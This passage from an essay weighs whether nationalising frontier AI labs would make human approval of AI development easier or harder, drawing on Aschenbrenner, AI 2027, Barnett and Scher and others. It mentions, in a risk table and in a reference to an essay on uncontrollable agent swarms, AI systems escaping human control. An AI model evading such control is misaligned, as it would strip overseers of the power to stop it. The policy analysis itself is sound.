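No American weapons project has accepted a board with the power to make binding decisions. The committee that advised on the first atomic bombs had no such power, and Truman rejected the advice of Oppenheimer's committee not to build the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department can likewise reject the recommendations of the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons sites. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules, but mostly for civilian power plants.

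The design also does not slow foreign rivals. Against Chinese labs with no such limit, the project could lose a three-month lead within weeks, like the lab with step-by-step approval in the earlier calculation. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that nobody will be able to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models in time, so the project would probably have to pause. A government that had set up the project to win a race would be tempted to weaken the board as soon as it had to pause.

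### Why a state might override caution

A classified project would silence many of the people who can object now. It could keep lab employees from signing public statements, as some have done, and keep outside evaluators from testing models and journalists from reporting what goes wrong. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of an AI project. In *AI 2027*, the military contract requires security clearances, and people who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear they will leak.

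A military goal would change what counts as a good reason to wait, because officials may think that waiting could lose a war, while a company might only lose a customer. The same officials would also be judging how close the enemy is to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the office that tracks Chinese progress kept apart from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven their haste.

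*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the broader criticism that describing AI as a national security emergency helps create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner says he is only predicting. Barnett and Scher similarly worry that the project itself could draw China into an arms race or provoke it into sabotage.

A single chain of command is the most direct threat to human approval. At present, an official who wants a lab to drop human approval has to find a law that applies, persuade the managers, or turn to a competitor. In a state project, that official could tell the staff to drop it.

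### Why a state might find caution easier

The best argument for a state project is that it would end the race among American labs. In the earlier example, a lab is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and three months ahead of China, so it can delay by only one month before the competitor catches up. If the two labs merged, they could delay by three months before China caught up. They also wouldn't need antitrust relief to coordinate, because they would be a single organization. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could set one standard for when to pause, and the least careful company couldn't gain by ignoring it.

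The state could also protect the models better. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, though it concedes that a national project wouldn't be easy to set up and secure. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal a model. Better security would let the project slow down with less fear of theft, but researchers might have to accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

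Only a government can sign a treaty, and it could comply with one more easily if it ran the research. Barnett and Scher point out that a halt would involve fewer developers, and that the government project could turn to building the technology to enforce it. But a government with the power to negotiate may still fail to reach a deal. In *AI 2027*, the two governments have worked on ways to verify an agreement, but they don't reach one because neither wants to be seen giving in.

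*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private project shared by the United States and its allies. Belfield thinks this would be safer, more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by one country or by big technology companies. Allies might object if the US government wanted to drop a safeguard. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be too slow if the American lead is three months.

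Barnett and Scher's ratings allow a rough comparison between a national project and "light-touch" development, in which private companies continue with little interference.

| Risk | National project | Light touch |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
| Lasting rule by a bad regime | High | Medium |

In the judgement of two researchers, a government takeover would do little about the danger that human approval is meant to reduce. They think it would mostly exchange the risk of misuse for greater risks of war and tyranny.

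### What depends on who governs

Under any president, a state project would have fewer domestic competitors and could have better security. Those advantages would make a slowdown possible, but the president would still have to choose it. A president who feared losing control of AI could use the project to stop development, while one who thought the dangers were a hoax could use the merged labs' computing power to speed it up.

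The arguments from the chain of command and from diplomacy therefore depend heavily on who runs the government. Aschenbrenner's claim that the government will be needed "regardless of the Administration" is hard to accept, because he also hopes to use part of the lead for safety, which requires leaders who are willing to do so. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, so the power to negotiate would add little caution under his administration.

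Congress could make the merged project less dependent on the president by giving a board like Hastings-Woodhouse's its authority in law. Otherwise a merger raises the stakes of every change of leadership, because one person could slow all the work or stop everyone from being careful. The leader of one lab among five may not be able to slow the others much and can't stop them from being careful.

### Whether a lab's warnings invite a takeover

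The Cairo Review argues that lab leaders strengthen the case for state control whenever they describe AI as decisive in world politics or close to a weapon. It singles out Amodei for combining warnings about catastrophe with calls for democracies to stay ahead of China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review argues that his objection has merit, even though he also wants to sell chips, because the comparison can bring about the controls it implies. Chinese officials may also interpret the comparison as a statement of American policy.

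Events in 2026 support this only in part. Anthropic's warning about Mythos led to new tests and release controls, but Trump dismissed Amodei's September essay warning about swarms of agents. Officials could use Mythos themselves, while the essay described AI that nobody could control. Officials may therefore be more likely to take over a lab that boasts of a powerful new capability than one that warns its models are unreliable.

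Hiding a major advance wouldn't protect a lab from a takeover, because one of the triggers The Cairo Review lists is the government discovering such an advance too late. Some labs would rather have the government set the rules. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide on safeguards. OpenAI could end up with more government involvement than it wanted, but it would have had some say in its form.

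### Whether the researchers would stay

A takeover would fail if the people who build the models left. Security clearances could exclude foreign researchers, including some who built the Mythos models. Others might refuse to work for the military or to live under constant monitoring. If the government took over to speed up development, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be among the most likely to leave, and the project would lose many of the people most inclined to question it. A project that took safety seriously might attract them. After the vote to slow down in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, giving it five times as much expertise as before.

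Staff can also resist a takeover while the state still needs them. In the same story, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when employees protest. But the story's AI systems already do most of the research, so losing people over security clearances hurts the work only somewhat. By June 2027, removing every human researcher would slow OpenBrain's work by half, a slowdown that a government in a hurry might accept.

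Automation makes it easier for a government to take over an AI lab, because a lab whose AI systems run most experiments by themselves needs only a small staff to keep going. If the lab instead requires a person who understands the work to approve each step, officials who seized it would have to persuade those people to cooperate or abandon the approvals.
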